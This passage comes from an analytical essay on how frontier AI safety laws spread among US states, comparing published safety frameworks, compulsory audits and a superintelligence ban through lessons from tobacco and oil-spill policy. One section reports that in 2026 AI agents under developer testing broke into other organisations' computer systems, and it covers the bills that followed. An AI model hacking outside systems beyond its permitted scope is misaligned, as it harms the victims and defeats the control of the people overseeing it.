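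The Illinois votes, unanimous in the House, also suggest that frontier AI rules do not yet divide the parties sharply. Republicans and Democrats in Congress have sponsored several AI bills together, but none has passed.

Acharya found that foreign ideas take hold when respected local people promote them. Scott Wiener in California and the two Illinois sponsors, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, fit this description. But Wiener also sponsored the bill that Newsom vetoed, and Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill has little chance of passing despite his commitment to it. Every bill needs a sponsor, so having one does not distinguish the bills that succeed from those that fail.

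The evidence on staff is mixed. Legislatures with few staff copy more text, yet the first three to pass frontier AI laws are among the best staffed in the country. Their staff may have helped them master a complex subject early, and legislatures with fewer staff may find it easier to copy a finished text later. Staff also matter after a law passes. The NYU centre wants Illinois's emergency agency to issue guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, and the agency needs people who understand the subject to do so.

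### Blocks from above

Tobacco provides the strongest evidence that preemption stops a measure from spreading. A state ban on local rules cut a city's odds of restricting smoking by 94 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues add that weaker federal tobacco rules also overrode stronger state efforts. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a mild one-line warning on cigarette packs. Companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack.

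Nobody can yet test this on AI, because Congress has not blocked the states' laws. New York and Illinois acted even though Congress might block their laws, and that possibility may have led them to act sooner. "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," Edly-Allen said at the Illinois signing, according to Dougherty.

The House's draft AI bill of June 2026 would preempt existing state laws as well as new ones for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

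### How incidents put a problem on the agenda

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines why American officials take up some problems and ignore others. Kingdon argued that change becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood allows action. He called such a moment a policy window and found that it usually closes quickly.

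An incident can create an opportunity to pass a safety measure, but advocates still need a proposal and enough votes. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied sudden, harmful events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time, such as earthquakes and oil spills. He found that these events lead to more change when an organised group is ready to use them.

Before the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, partly because members disagreed over whether a federal law should override the states' laws. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and in August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let the states keep their own rules.

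Bommasani and colleagues describe an incident with much less effect. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-spreading program that compromised 5 to 10 per cent of computers on the internet within a day. The press covered it widely, and a court convicted Morris under an existing law. The government funded a centre to coordinate responses to later attacks but did not require safer design. The weaknesses the program exploited remained as the internet became commercial.

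### What followed the AI incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents cannot explain the three state frontier laws, which all came before them. But Illinois's sponsors cited earlier events, including an attack on a water utility that involved AI.

New proposals came quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act of July was a response to the first attack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, citing the hackings (Slashdot, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings*). By 1 October, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make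 the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the July attack, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. At a hearing on 30 September, senators asked researchers and lawyers how to hold developers liable, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

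Far fewer of these efforts became law. The clearest new safety laws were two that Newsom signed in early September. SB 813 tells a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither contains a shutdown duty. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the incidents may have helped them pass but did not prompt them. This fits Kingdon's theory that an existing proposal can use a policy window better than one that somebody still has to write.

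The most serious attempt in Congress came from a group of senators that included the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would have given AI companies a legal duty to take care and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws. People close to the talks said the senators acted mainly because of the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction, so even this draft was not simply a response to the attacks.

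Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate on 16 September. They cited the incidents in asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, and urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

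So far, the incidents have produced much more activity than law. One reason may be that legislators had too many proposals to choose from: liability, shutdown powers, government standards, audits and an outright ban. An election was also approaching. But fewer than five months had passed since the July attack, and Congress took 17 months to act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The incidents could still lead to a federal law, which could override stronger state rules.

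### How far tobacco is a guide

Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments can largely regulate tobacco within their own borders, despite some smuggling, but that computing technologies cross borders. They add that smokers can reduce their risk by quitting, whereas people cannot opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely.

Ireland's ban on smoking in pubs protected bar staff only in Ireland, so tobacco campaigners could reasonably measure progress by counting the countries that had bans. One state's frontier AI law can protect people in places that have no such law, but even a strict law does not protect anyone from a dangerous model whose developer is beyond its reach. AI campaigners therefore learn more by counting how many leading developers the laws bind.

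The contrast is weaker for everyday uses of AI. A country can regulate how its own employers use AI to choose staff, much as it regulates smoking in its restaurants.

Tobacco companies fought most restrictions, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's law, and in September OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules. Industry support should make laws easier to pass, but it also gives companies more chance to shape them. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

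Tobacco also kills slowly, so no single death shocked legislators, and campaigners had to rely on statistics and lawsuits. American lawsuits exposed what the companies had known about the harm and led in 1998 to a settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general. The settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion in its first 25 years. Lawsuits over AI incidents might likewise reveal more than companies now report and give legislators evidence they lack.

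### When one law already binds every developer

Suppose a large jurisdiction, A, requires every leading developer to publish and follow a safety framework. Each company uses the same framework wherever it sells its models. A second jurisdiction, B, is considering an identical law.

If A enforces its law perfectly, B's copy adds paperwork but no protection. If A enforces it imperfectly, B can catch breaches that A misses. If officials in A and B would each catch half of all breaches, working independently, together they would catch 75 per cent. A third such jurisdiction would raise this to 87.5 per cent and a fourth to about 94 per cent, so each copy adds half as much as the one before.

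The real gain would be smaller, because the officials would depend on many of the same company reports and whistleblowers. If A and B catch exactly the same breaches, B adds only a second fine, and fines as small as California's are unlikely to change what a company does.

B's copy also stays in force if A repeals its law, but a single event could remove both. Congress could override the California, New York and Illinois laws together, so a copy in another country would be a better safeguard than a copy in a fourth state, provided that country could enforce it against American companies.

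A second jurisdiction's law adds more when it is stricter than the first's, as with Illinois's audits, and more still when the second jurisdiction is home to a developer the first can't reach. In practice no jurisdiction binds every leading developer, since California can do little about a company with no staff, assets or customers there. When an identical law covers the same companies, the extra benefit is mostly a backup in case the first jurisdiction doesn't enforce its own law, and that benefit shrinks with each copy.

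### Why early patterns may not last

Mallinson and Jansa tested how much the results of diffusion studies depend on when researchers carry them out. They took 83 policies that had each reached at least 42 American states and first estimated a hazard model using only the data up to the fifth year with adoptions. They then added the later years one at a time, re-estimating the model each time.

The estimated influence of neighbouring states changed sharply until about 20 states had adopted a policy, and its statistical significance could change even after that. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, the influence became significant, lost significance and regained it as the number of adopters rose from 30 to 48. For laws against hazing (the abuse of new members by student groups), the ideology of earlier adopters seemed to matter only when between 16 and 19 states had adopted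 them. An early study of medical marijuana laws found that they spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers added later adoptions.

This happens partly because governments adopt at different stages. The first adopters tend to have more resources and wide contacts. Public opinion matters more for those in the middle, and later adopters respond more to the sense that everyone else has acted. States that adopt AI laws in 2030 may therefore have quite different reasons from California's.

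Three frontier AI laws are far too few to fit a statistical model. A common rule of thumb asks for at least ten adoptions per predictor, so the six predictors above would need 60, more than there are states. Some statisticians accept five per predictor, which would still require 30.

A model also could not estimate the effect of the governor's party. Three of the 24 states with Democratic governors have adopted a frontier law, for odds of 3 to 21, and none of the 26 with Republican governors has, for odds of zero, so the odds ratio is infinite. Statisticians call this perfect separation, and Mallinson and Jansa encountered it in some of their smallest samples. If one state with a Republican governor adopted a law, the ratio would fall to about 3.6.

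Their models were deliberately simple, and they chose only policies that spread widely, so they could not show how estimates behave for policies that stall. They still think researchers should study AI laws from the start, as long as nobody treats the early findings as general rules.

### Three measures compared

The ratings in this table are judgements from the evidence so far, not the results of a model.

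| Condition | Published safety frameworks | Compulsory outside audits | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low added cost | Strong: the largest developers already publish them | Moderate: auditors check a company's own promises | Weak: it would stop work that companies now do |
| Large first market | Strong: California | Moderate: Illinois was first | Weak: nobody has adopted one |
| Party support | Moderate: only Democratic governors have signed | Moderate: one Democratic governor, with many Republican votes | Weak: sponsors, but no governing party |
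| Local sponsors and staff | Strong in three states | Moderate: strong in Illinois | Moderate: sponsors in Britain and the US, but few staff |
| Public incident | Weak: the laws came first | Moderate: incidents strengthen the case for outside checks | Moderate: more attention, no law |
| No block from above | Uncertain: Congress may adopt a similar duty | Weak: Congress may drop audits when it overrides the states | Strong for a national ban, weak for a state one |

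Published frameworks seem the most likely to spread, for example to Massachusetts, because they place little burden on large developers and legislators can copy a tested text. But another American copy of this measure would add less than a copy of any other.

Audits will probably spread more slowly, since trade groups oppose them and Illinois's first audits are at least a year away. But campaigners may not need many copies of the audit clause. Helping Illinois carry out its law could achieve more than passing the same clause in a small state. The largest risk is a federal law that overrides Illinois's and leaves out the audits.

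A ban on superintelligence is the measure least likely to spread by ordinary copying, yet it depends most on spreading. A government that adopts one alone accepts the drawbacks without getting much protection. Supporters of a ban therefore need several powerful governments to act at about the same time, which is more like negotiating an arms treaty than passing a model bill. This ranking assumes that no catastrophe happens first. After one, governments might adopt a measure within weeks, even if they had refused it for years. Most American states moved that quickly to issue stay-at-home orders in 2020.
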